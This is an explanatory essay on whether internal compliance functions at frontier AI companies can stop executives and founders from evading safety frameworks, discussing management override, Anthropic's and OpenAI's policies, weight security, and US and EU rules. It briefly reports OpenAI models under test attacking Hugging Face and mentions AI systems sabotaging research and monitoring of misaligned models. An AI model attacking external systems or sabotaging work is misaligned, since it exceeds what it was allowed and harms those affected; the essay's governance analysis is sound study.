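# Can internal compliance functions at AI companies stop senior insiders who intend to evade them?

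## What a compliance function is and why senior people are its hardest case

A compliance function is the staff and procedures inside a company that prevent, detect and respond to breaches of the law or the company's own rules. Banks, drug makers and arms exporters have had them for decades. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now depend on similar arrangements to manage less familiar dangers. Their staff test new models for hazardous abilities, such as helping people make weapons. They also guard the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. The leading companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that specify which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions.

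Most of the people who do this work report, directly or through a superior or two, to the executives who want the models built and sold. The hardest people for them to check are therefore senior insiders, meaning executives, founders, directors and technical leaders with authority over the staff or systems meant to check them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2001), which writes the guidelines federal judges use to sentence companies, defined a narrower category of "high-level personnel". It covers people with substantial control over an organisation or a substantial role in its policy, such as directors, executive officers, heads of major units and large owners. An engineer who makes no policy but administers the computers that hold the model weights would probably fall outside this category, but could do as much damage as a director.

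### The work and who oversees it

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) gives the clearest short account of what a compliance function does. In that account, compliance staff turn the law into written guidance, advise managers, and assess the risks of new products before launch. They sit on the bank's new-products committee if it has one. They also test whether employees follow procedures. They may open investigations on their own initiative, look at any file they need, and hire outside specialists.

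At an AI company, for example, a written rule might forbid the release of a model until a safety team has tested it for dangerous capabilities. A reviewer would read the results and approve or refuse the release. Monitoring software would record who has used or copied the model. An engineer who believed a colleague had skipped a test could report it through a confidential channel. An investigator would then look into the report, and a manager would discipline whoever broke the rule.

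The Basel Committee recommends several protections for compliance staff. Their pay should not depend on the results of the business line they check. They should be free to report breaches without fear of retaliation and to go directly to the board when that seems necessary. When the head of compliance leaves, the board and the regulator should learn why. But the same document makes senior management responsible for setting up the function, receiving its regular reports and seeing that breaches lead to discipline, and it describes the function's purpose as assisting senior management.

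American law divides responsibility in much the same way. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2021), a company that wants credit for its compliance program must have procedures "to prevent and detect criminal conduct", a board that exercises reasonable oversight, and high-level personnel who ensure that the program is effective. This makes sense because compliance staff get neither budgets nor cooperation without the backing of top managers, and people below those managers commit most breaches. The arrangement is weak only when the person responsible for the program is the one breaking the rules.

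Large companies often describe the whole structure with the three lines model, which The IIA (2020), the professional body for internal auditors, put into its modern form. Operating managers make up the first line, specialists in risk and compliance the second, and internal audit the third. Internal audit is a unit that tests the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. In an AI company the roles would fall roughly like this:

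| Line | Who they are | What they do | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research, engineering and product managers | Build and release models, and manage the risks of doing so | The chief executive, through ordinary management |
| Second | Safety reviewers, security staff, compliance officers | Advise, monitor and challenge the operating managers | Senior management, sometimes with a direct line to the board as well |
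| Third | Internal auditors | Test whether the work of managers and reviewers is adequate | The board, which hires and dismisses their chief |

The board sits above all of them, and directors of companies incorporated in Delaware have an oversight duty to set up a reporting system and act on its warnings. But much of what the board hears comes from management, and The IIA describes the chief executive as the usual focal point for that communication. A direct line from the compliance chief to the board helps, but according to the position paper, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". The institute's Australian branch, IIA-Australia (2026), likewise places the first two lines inside the management structure and only internal audit outside it. In July 2026 the institute replaced the 2020 paper with a restatement of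 the model, announced in The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) and written mainly for boards. The restatement keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

The safety reviewers and security staff an AI company mostly relies on belong to the part of the structure that management controls. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) urges AI companies to add the third line, internal audit, but warns that senior management can capture it.

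### What it would mean to stop someone

A compliance function might prevent misconduct by a senior insider, detect it early enough to limit the harm, or help punish the offender and so deter others. A control can do one of these without doing the others. For example, a log of every copy made of a model's weights won't stop someone who has permission to copy them, but the security team may find the copy in the log the next morning.

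*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a rulebook on fraud from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, draws a similar distinction between prevention, which reduces the opportunities for fraud, and deterrence, which persuades people to refrain because they expect detection and punishment. Deterrence therefore depends on the insider's own estimate of the chance of getting caught. An executive who knows exactly what the monitoring covers may estimate that chance fairly accurately.

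The value of late detection depends on the offence. A prosecutor who uncovers a bribe years later can still fine the company and take back the profit, but nobody can recall model weights once a stranger has had them for a few hours. Delay is also common. *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Ludemann and Radnedge, 2019), by two investigators at the consultancy Kroll, notes that months or years can pass between an incident and its discovery, and that the compliance program appears to work in the meantime. An AI company therefore needs prevention more than most firms do. The US government's rules for its own agencies, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), now also give priority to preventive controls.

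Senior offenders are also harder to punish. Basel's scheme leaves discipline to senior management, which works for a trader or an engineer, but only the board, the owners or the state can discipline a chief executive. Organisations sometimes keep fraud cases from law enforcement. Some of them told the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) that internal discipline was a reason, and some said they feared bad publicity. A board would presumably fear publicity more if the offender were a founder than if they were a clerk.

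### Direction, deception and changing the rule

Management override is the use of rank to set aside a control that works as designed for everyone else. Accountants have long worried about it. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, called it the "Achilles' heel of fraud prevention" in the subtitle of *Management override of internal controls* (2005), its guidance for the board committees that oversee financial reporting. In *Achilles' heel*, Morrow explains that controls have this weakness because the managers who design and run them can also bypass them.

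IAASB also requires auditors to treat management override of controls as a risk in every audit, whatever they think of the managers, because nobody can predict how managers will do it. Auditors must test accounting entries, look for bias in management's estimates, ask whether large, unusual transactions have a real business purpose, and vary their procedures unpredictably. Even so, IAASB accepts that an auditor is more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees.

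A senior insider can defeat a control in three main ways, and rank helps with each of them differently.

**Direction** means that the insider orders the people who run a control to bypass it. For example, a chief executive tells the head of security to send an unreleased model to a business partner before the export review is complete, and the head of security, who could be fired that afternoon, sends it. A familiar example in accounting is the false journal entry. *Guidance issued on management override of internal controls*, a notice of the AICPA guidance, identifies the finance chief and the controller as the people who usually devise these entries, with lower-level accounting staff also involved.

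In **deception**, the insider leaves the control running but feeds it false information. For example, a research director might tell the safety reviewers that a training run is a small efficiency experiment, knowing that it will probably produce a model powerful enough to require their full set of tests. Rank is less essential here, but it brings trust and knowledge of where the gaps are. In ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024), which reports on an earlier ACFE study, ACFE's Andi McNeal names both that knowledge and the power to override controls as advantages of people at the top.

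**Changing the rule.** The insider uses legitimate authority to change a rule that is in the way. *A founder's new model fails a required test. The founder persuades the leadership team to amend the safety framework, and the company releases the model the following week in compliance with the amended version.* The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act involving deception. An open amendment involves no deception, so an auditor looking for fraud would find nothing to report.

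A senior person who orders a subordinate to evade the rules leaves at least one witness, so the outcome depends on whether the subordinate refuses or speaks up. Deception may leave no witness, only records that contradict the story. Changing a rule leaves a dated document that anyone with access can read, but compliance staff then have no breach to pursue. Protecting the head of security from dismissal would help against improper orders but do little against a research director who lies well.

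Bribery and sanctions prosecutions show executives directing violations, and export-control cases show what happens when people conceal a sale from compliance staff. Lawful rule changes rarely reach a court, so the best evidence on them is in the AI companies' own frameworks and the provisions on who may amend those frameworks.

Fraud tends to cause larger losses when the offender is senior. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The version on the website of ACFE's Mexican chapter, *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), puts the median loss at $475,000 when the offender was an owner or executive and $50,000 for an ordinary employee. Schemes with three or more participants cost a median of $324,000, against $55,000 for a lone offender, which matters because an executive who directs a fraud has people available to take part. More than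 half the cases arose because controls were missing or someone overrode them. The accounting firm PBMares gives the breakdown as 33 percent missing and 19 percent overridden.

Executives have access to larger sums, so part of the gap in losses would exist even if controls bound everyone equally. The figures also include only cases that somebody discovered. Missing controls were a more common problem than overridden ones, which suggests that ordinary compliance work still has plenty to do. Controls also have some use against top managers, even though those managers can override them. After the Enron collapse, American law began to require outside auditors to assess large companies' financial controls. Sceptics objected that top managers could override any of them, but research publicised by the American Accounting Association (2017) found that the assessments could give early warning of frauds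 that came to light later. This is evidence that the assessments can help detect fraud, but it leaves open whether the controls prevented any.

### Crimes that help the company

Insiders can commit offences against the company, which take from it, or offences for the company, which bring it profit. Embezzlement is an offence against the company. So is an AI executive secretly selling the model weights to a foreign buyer for personal gain. Offences for the company include paying a bribe to win a contract, or concealing a failed safety test so that the company can launch ahead of a rival. Some cases are both, such as when managers inflate earnings to raise the share price and their own bonuses.

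Colleagues have less reason to expose an offence that brings in revenue than a theft from the company. A theft leaves money missing and an account that doesn't balance, and the owners and honest managers all want the culprit found. Revenue from an offence makes the accounts look better, and no one inside has an obvious reason to complain. A subordinate who helps can regard it as loyalty, and will often benefit through a bonus or shares. Compliance staff may benefit too. The Basel Committee objects to tying their pay to the performance of the business line they check, but generally accepts tying it to the performance of the bank as a whole.

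An insider who breaks rules to benefit the company therefore needs to hide less and meets less resistance. The ACFE figures are also of limited use for understanding AI companies, because ACFE treats the employer as the victim. Its cases lean towards offences against the company, which companies have the most reason to look for. The evasions that matter most for AI safety, such as skipping a test or releasing a model early, would usually be meant to benefit the company.

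### The careless, the unconvinced and the evasive

Three executives might each release a model without the required test. The first forgot or was too busy. The second thinks the test is worthless, says so openly, and goes ahead after misreading how much discretion the rules allow. Only the third intends to evade, because this executive knows the rule forbids the release and takes steps to keep the reviewers from finding out.

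Controls work very differently on people who forget a rule, people who disagree with it, and people who intend to evade it. A checklist or an automatic reminder catches the first group, and a clear appeals procedure may satisfy the second. Someone intent on evasion falsifies the checklist or arranges for a friend to hear the appeal. The IAASB warns auditors that procedures that work well against error may fail against fraud. Ludemann and Radnedge similarly complain that companies that build compliance programs to satisfy regulators can underestimate the motives and skill of people who want to get around them. They add that internal audits of such programs generally check that the procedures exist. A company can therefore catch and correct hundreds of mistakes without learning how well its controls would work against its own chief executive.

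People move between these categories. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Management Override* counts officials with "too many important things to do" to follow controls among those who override them. Such an official may have no dishonest purpose, but staff who get used to letting one skip controls will probably let a dishonest successor do the same. The IAASB notes that earnings manipulation may begin with small adjustments and grow under pressure, and that otherwise honest people can commit fraud when the pressure is strong enough.

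An AI executive may deceive reviewers because they honestly believe that a safety rule is mistaken, or that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful competitor. This is still evasion, because the executive knows what the rule requires and acts to keep anyone from applying it. Changes to the rule itself are harder to judge. A founder might amend a safety framework because a test measured the wrong thing or because the model failed it, and the amended document would read the same either way.

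## Safety and security controls inside AI companies and who can override them

By December 2025, twelve AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, shows that the frameworks are similar in outline. Most set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

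Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable any of the catastrophic scenarios on its list. xAI's document describes numerical thresholds that the company "may utilize", but does not commit it to using them.

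The table shows the five frameworks as of the end of 2025. Its last column draws on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether each company describes an executive whose job is to manage these risks.

| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | Written condition for halting development | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|
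| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, such as help with weapons or automated AI research | Yes | Described in detail |
| OpenAI | High and Critical capability levels | Yes | Not described |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Yes | Not described |
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk levels | Yes | Not described |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds | No, only for halting deployment | Not described |

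A threshold has no effect until someone decides that a model has crossed it. At OpenAI, the thresholds are based on threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, but other staff run the assessments. Executives can reorganise those staff, which can weaken a review without breaking any written rule. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

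### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic documents its decision rights in unusual detail, so its policy is the best place to see how they fit together. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Above them are the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

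| Power | Who holds it | Who must agree or be told |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, told promptly afterwards |
| Make the same judgement when it relies heavily on the risks competitors already pose | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve |
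| Interpret the policy in a doubtful case | Responsible Scaling Officer | No notice specified |
| Depart from safeguards described in a Risk Report | No holder specified | Readers of a later Risk Report, if the departure is noteworthy |
| Amend the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Trust consulted; public told by the day the change takes effect |
| Receive reports of breaches | Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer | Board, every quarter, and promptly if a confirmed breach poses a material safety risk |

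The policy has no formal procedure for granting exceptions. In practice, the officer could make an exception by interpreting the policy generously, or the company could depart from the policy and disclose the departure months later.

If the chief executive and the officer both want to release a model whose risk assessment is doubtful, they can judge the assessment adequate. If a clause would block the release, the officer can interpret it, and the two can ask the board to change it. An employee who objects can complain to the officer or to another executive. The board learns of the decision promptly, but only after it has been made.

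The arrangement does have checks. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, and any of them might object. Until July, every employee with regular clearance was entitled to it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The Trust can demand an outside review. About once a year, a third party examines whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

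The officer is also a check on the chief executive, since the policy gives the final judgement to both. The strength of that check depends on who can dismiss the officer, which the policy does not specify. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no such requirement for a complaint about the chief executive.

Most companies publish less than this. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. This vagueness helps senior insiders, because it is hard to show that an executive exceeded their authority if nobody outside the executive suite knows who was allowed to make the decision.

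### How a rule gets rewritten

Anthropic's public history of its policy includes a small example of a company relaxing a rule after breaking it (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, the company disclosed that a review of its own compliance had found that it finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the deadline to six months. The lapse was trivial and the explanation is plausible, but an executive trying to escape a rule could likewise miss a requirement, explain why it was unhelpful, and relax it.

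The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to show either that a model was far enough below the next capability threshold or that the stronger safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. These obligations did not depend on what competitors did.

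On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite that took effect the same day. The timing doesn't show that the assessment led to the rewrite, which must have been under way for some time given its size.

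Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the company's earlier commitments into plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also began publishing a safety roadmap, which it described as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

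Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new version also added some constraints. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that this lets the company signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable, even when it decides to proceed. Anthropic also promised to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if every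 serious competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. These are the four companies that had a written condition for halting development in the table above. Two months before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk against their competitors.

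The disagreement is over whether a pause by one company would make the world safer. If it wouldn't, a promise to pause regardless of competitors is a bad promise, and an honest company should withdraw it. But an executive who simply wants to launch can use the same argument about competitors, and it becomes available exactly when a pause would hurt the company most.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by 8 July. One change strengthened outside control by giving the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Two others concerned the threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. The July amendment clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not count, even if it was much faster than it would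 be without AI. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define.

Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after this change, even though the change looks like one a company might make to avoid reaching a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a prospectus filed on 10 November, based the declaration on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones. The declaration is some evidence of good faith, but it also committed Anthropic to less than it would have under a policy with an unconditional promise to pause. Under version 3.4, the main fixed consequence is an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold. It is unclear when even this duty begins, because Anthropic had written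 the day before the filing that it did not consider its newest released model to be over the threshold.

Amending the policy has drawbacks for an insider who wants to evade it. Anthropic's chief executive needs the officer's cooperation and the board's approval, and outsiders can read the result, though reading it closely takes work. Anthropic's version history offers marked-up comparisons for most of the minor revisions but none for version 3.0, perhaps because that version was a complete rewrite and a comparison would be useless.

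### Insiders and the model weights

In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for protecting model weights. No one would have permanent, high-level access. An employee who needed the weights would give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device, get a colleague's approval and receive temporary access with the fewest permissions possible. Security staff would monitor access and plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in use.

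Requiring a second person's approval is a good defence against a thief acting alone, including a senior one. It is weaker against an executive who can order the second person to approve. An approver outside the executive's chain of command would help, but Anthropic's outline put security programs under a risk council sponsored by executive leadership.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of people these defences had to stop, a change it called a minor revision to a footnote. Its security standard at the time, ASL-3, already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

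It gave two reasons. For weapons, the main danger was that many people would get hold of a model without working safeguards, and this was more likely to happen through a technique for defeating the safeguards than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore added little to the risk. For automated research, the danger was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't require theft. Both arguments may have been right for the models of 2025. But senior technical staff are among the few people who could steal the weights, and a single theft would put the weights outside the company's control.

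The current policy treats insiders as a much more serious threat, at least on paper. It recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, companies prevent even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from causing catastrophe. It says this will probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". No other provision in these frameworks addresses senior insiders as directly. But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic cannot commit to following alone.

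Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to collect records of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This could make deception much riskier for a research director. But it would still mainly detect such behaviour, and its usefulness against a chief executive depends on who receives the alerts. Anthropic says it has now met the threshold at which it thinks the industry needs controls that bind chief executives.

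Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also treats weight security as one of several ways to block harmful actions by misaligned models. The report covers a review that takes place before staff use a model internally. This timing matters because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before the public sees it.

### The pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework contained an unusually clear promise to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level, until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, after OpenAI models under test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, some safety experts argued that the company might already have reached that level.

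On 18 August, OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's stated reasons were the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development in response to safety concerns.

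This is the best recent example of an internal control that seems to have held. OpenAI acknowledged that the pause brought great cost and delay to its research, and it estimated that the expanded monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. The company also disclosed the rating without waiting for certainty. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

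The written rule's contribution is less clear. OpenAI dates its finding about Astra to 7 August. If the two-week pause had ended by the time of the announcement, it began no later than 4 August, so the formal finding can't have been the only trigger. A 10 August news report, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), described a halt to some "internal activities" involving the new model. Development did not stop completely, since smaller training runs and some work on Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI could argue that this work met the required standard.

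There is also no sign that anyone senior tried to prevent the pause. OpenAI did not identify in its announcement who ordered the pause or who can end it. The company had just had an embarrassing security failure, and its leaders had good reasons of their own to slow down. The episode shows that a framework can support a decision leaders are willing to make, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a chief executive wanted to continue and hid the test results.

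One of OpenAI's new procedures could matter more in such a case because it lets staff pause work without an executive's permission. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An executive who wanted the work to continue would have to overrule them openly. But the system monitors what models do, so it would not detect an executive giving reviewers a misleading description of a project.

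OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as deployment and to suit more capable models. These aims are sensible, but the company is rewriting the rule shortly after it first became burdensome. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described successive layers of protection: isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. These protections, too, mainly restrain models and outside users.

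Anthropic took a similar step on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since April, the company's policy has explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it thinks fit. This lets a chief executive be more cautious than the rules require, but a less cautious successor would have the same discretion.

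### What the law requires

California's SB 53 makes an AI company's safety framework legally binding. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework covering matters such as risk assessment and the security of model weights, including against transfer by insiders. If they don't, they face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

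SB 53 also requires large developers to give the staff who manage these risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers or violations, and to send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. The law separately protects employees who report to the authorities. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

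New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but requires more detailed frameworks and allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents.

The European Union's Code of Practice covers company organisation in more detail. It is a voluntary way of complying with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show its compliance in other ways. Signatories promise to keep risk management staff independent, to give them adequate resources and incentives to estimate risks correctly, and to let employees challenge decisions. They must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. They agree to bring in outside evaluators for most new models.

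The Code's security rules bear directly on senior insiders. Each company chooses which attackers to defend against, but must include insider threats. On its own, a security standard that excluded every sophisticated insider, as Anthropic's did in 2025, would fit poorly with that requirement. However, under Anthropic's policy, separate documents will address legal requirements that go beyond it.

All three sets of rules let the company choose its own thresholds and make its own release decisions. SB 53 may encourage vague frameworks, because specific commitments are easier to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company risks a fine if it ignores its framework, but it can amend the framework first and comply with the new version. The legal duty therefore constrains secret evasion of the framework more than changes to it.

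### How the frameworks score

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public information and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which did not answer the survey, fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Axios notes that several reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The low grades partly reflect how much safety the reviewers think the technology needs.

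In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks more mechanically. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

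These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not whether the promises are good or whether anyone keeps them. A company with strong unwritten practices would score badly. Anthropic's score also predates its 2026 rewrite.

The governance results are the most relevant to senior insiders. Anthropic scored 75 percent on having a dedicated executive risk officer, three other companies scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role, and the remaining eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the twelve would score 75 percent on governance overall, while the median score was 20 percent. This gap was the widest of any category. The researchers suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

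## Compliance programs on paper and compliance programs that work

A company can have a detailed safety framework, a compliance chief and a hotline, and still behave much as it would without them. A paper program like this does little to stop a senior insider who wants to evade the rules. It may even help the insider, because regulators and directors who see the documents have less reason to look further.

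A company acting in good faith can still end up with a compliance program that exists only on paper, because American law rewards companies for having a program and outsiders can see a program's parts much more easily than its effects.

### How the law came to reward programs

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) traces the modern program to American corruption scandals of the 1970s and 1980s, in which numerous defence contractors defrauded the government. The contractors agreed to police themselves. They preferred this to outside regulation, and it saved regulators work. In 1991 the U.S. Sentencing Commission added a financial incentive by letting companies with effective programs have their fines reduced, by up to 95 percent in some cases.

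Soltes cites the example of a company with more than 5,000 employees whose staff cause a $10 million loss. An effective program lowers the company's possible fines from $20–40 million to $4–8 million. Senior Justice Department officials also told prosecutors to consider a company's program when deciding whether to charge it.

A company under investigation therefore wants to show that it had a compliance program. Its lawyers can easily hand over the code of conduct, the hotline number and the training log. It is much harder to show that the program prevented a bribe, since a bribe that nobody paid leaves no record. An industry of consultants, software firms and training companies grew up to supply the parts that are easy to show.

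The sentencing guidelines generally withhold the reduction for compliance programs if high-level personnel took part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it. A company can still qualify if it meets several conditions, including that its compliance chief reports directly to the board and that its program detected the offence before outsiders did.

Other countries have copied the American model. Italian law lets a company avoid charges if it can prove that it had an effective program before the offence. According to Soltes, a Milan court applied this rule for the first time in 2009. It spared the construction company Impregilo over an offence linked to its chief executive and chairman, because it considered the program effective. Evidently, a court can find a program effective even if it did not restrain the two most powerful people in the company.

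### The three questions prosecutors ask

American prosecutors judge a compliance program by asking whether it is well designed, whether it has adequate resources and power, and whether it works in practice. These questions come from the Justice Department's current guidance, as described in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). At an AI company, the question about power would include whether a safety reviewer can delay a launch that the chief executive wants, and the question about practice would include whether a reviewer has ever done so.

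The policy changes of 2025 and 2026 left these questions in place and mostly concerned what a company gains by coming forward. On 10 March 2026 the department released a corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal cases except antitrust, the first of its kind according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). It replaced various older policies, including one the Criminal Division issued in May 2025. Manatt's *DOJ's First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that prosecutors will decline to charge a company that discloses and remedies its misconduct and cooperates with them, unless there are aggravating circumstances. To get full credit for cooperating, companies must also tell prosecutors what they know about the individuals responsible, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

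This sets the company's interests against those of a guilty executive, which should help. But somebody has to decide to disclose, and if the offender is the chief executive, the compliance chief has to persuade the board to act against the person who normally speaks for the company.

On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) added guidance on companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. Records of warnings may matter most for senior insiders, because an executive who overruled a reviewer will find it harder to claim ignorance if the reviewer's objection is on file.

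The guidance also allows prosecutors to credit a sensible program that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if it caught the problem in time for the company to fix and report it. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" are not enough by themselves. But the guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of keeping records. It also concerns federal law, and an executive who breaks the company's own safety framework may not have committed a federal crime.

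Rewards of this kind work only if companies expect prosecutors to apply the criteria evenly. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reported in November 2026 that observers saw a pattern in which the department's third-ranking official intervened in pending criminal cases involving corporations. Andrew Weissmann, who once ran the department's Fraud Section, complained the day after the AI guidance came out that the department was not applying it to the chipmaker Nvidia. That is one critic's opinion, but if executives come to think access to officials protects them better than a good program would, they have less reason to pay for one.

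### Counting what is easy to count

In 2015 Weissmann hired Hui Chen as the Justice Department's first compliance expert, to help prosecutors tell real programs from hollow ones. Companies routinely showed her large binders of policies and counted the controls in their financial systems, but they offered no evidence of having tested any of it and did not track how often employees broke the rules. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail—and How to Fix Them* (2018), Chen and Soltes argue that the underlying problem is measurement, and that companies keep adding parts to their programs because they can't tell which ones work.

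In 2012, prosecutors charged Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee, in a case about bribing a government official. Morgan Stanley had given him seven compliance training sessions and 35 reminders about what he went on to do. The Justice Department decided not to prosecute the bank, and many people took this as an endorsement of its compliance program. But Peterson said that for a training teleconference, you only had to announce your name and "they check the box that says he's complied". He said you could then quietly hang up, or put the phone aside and do other work.

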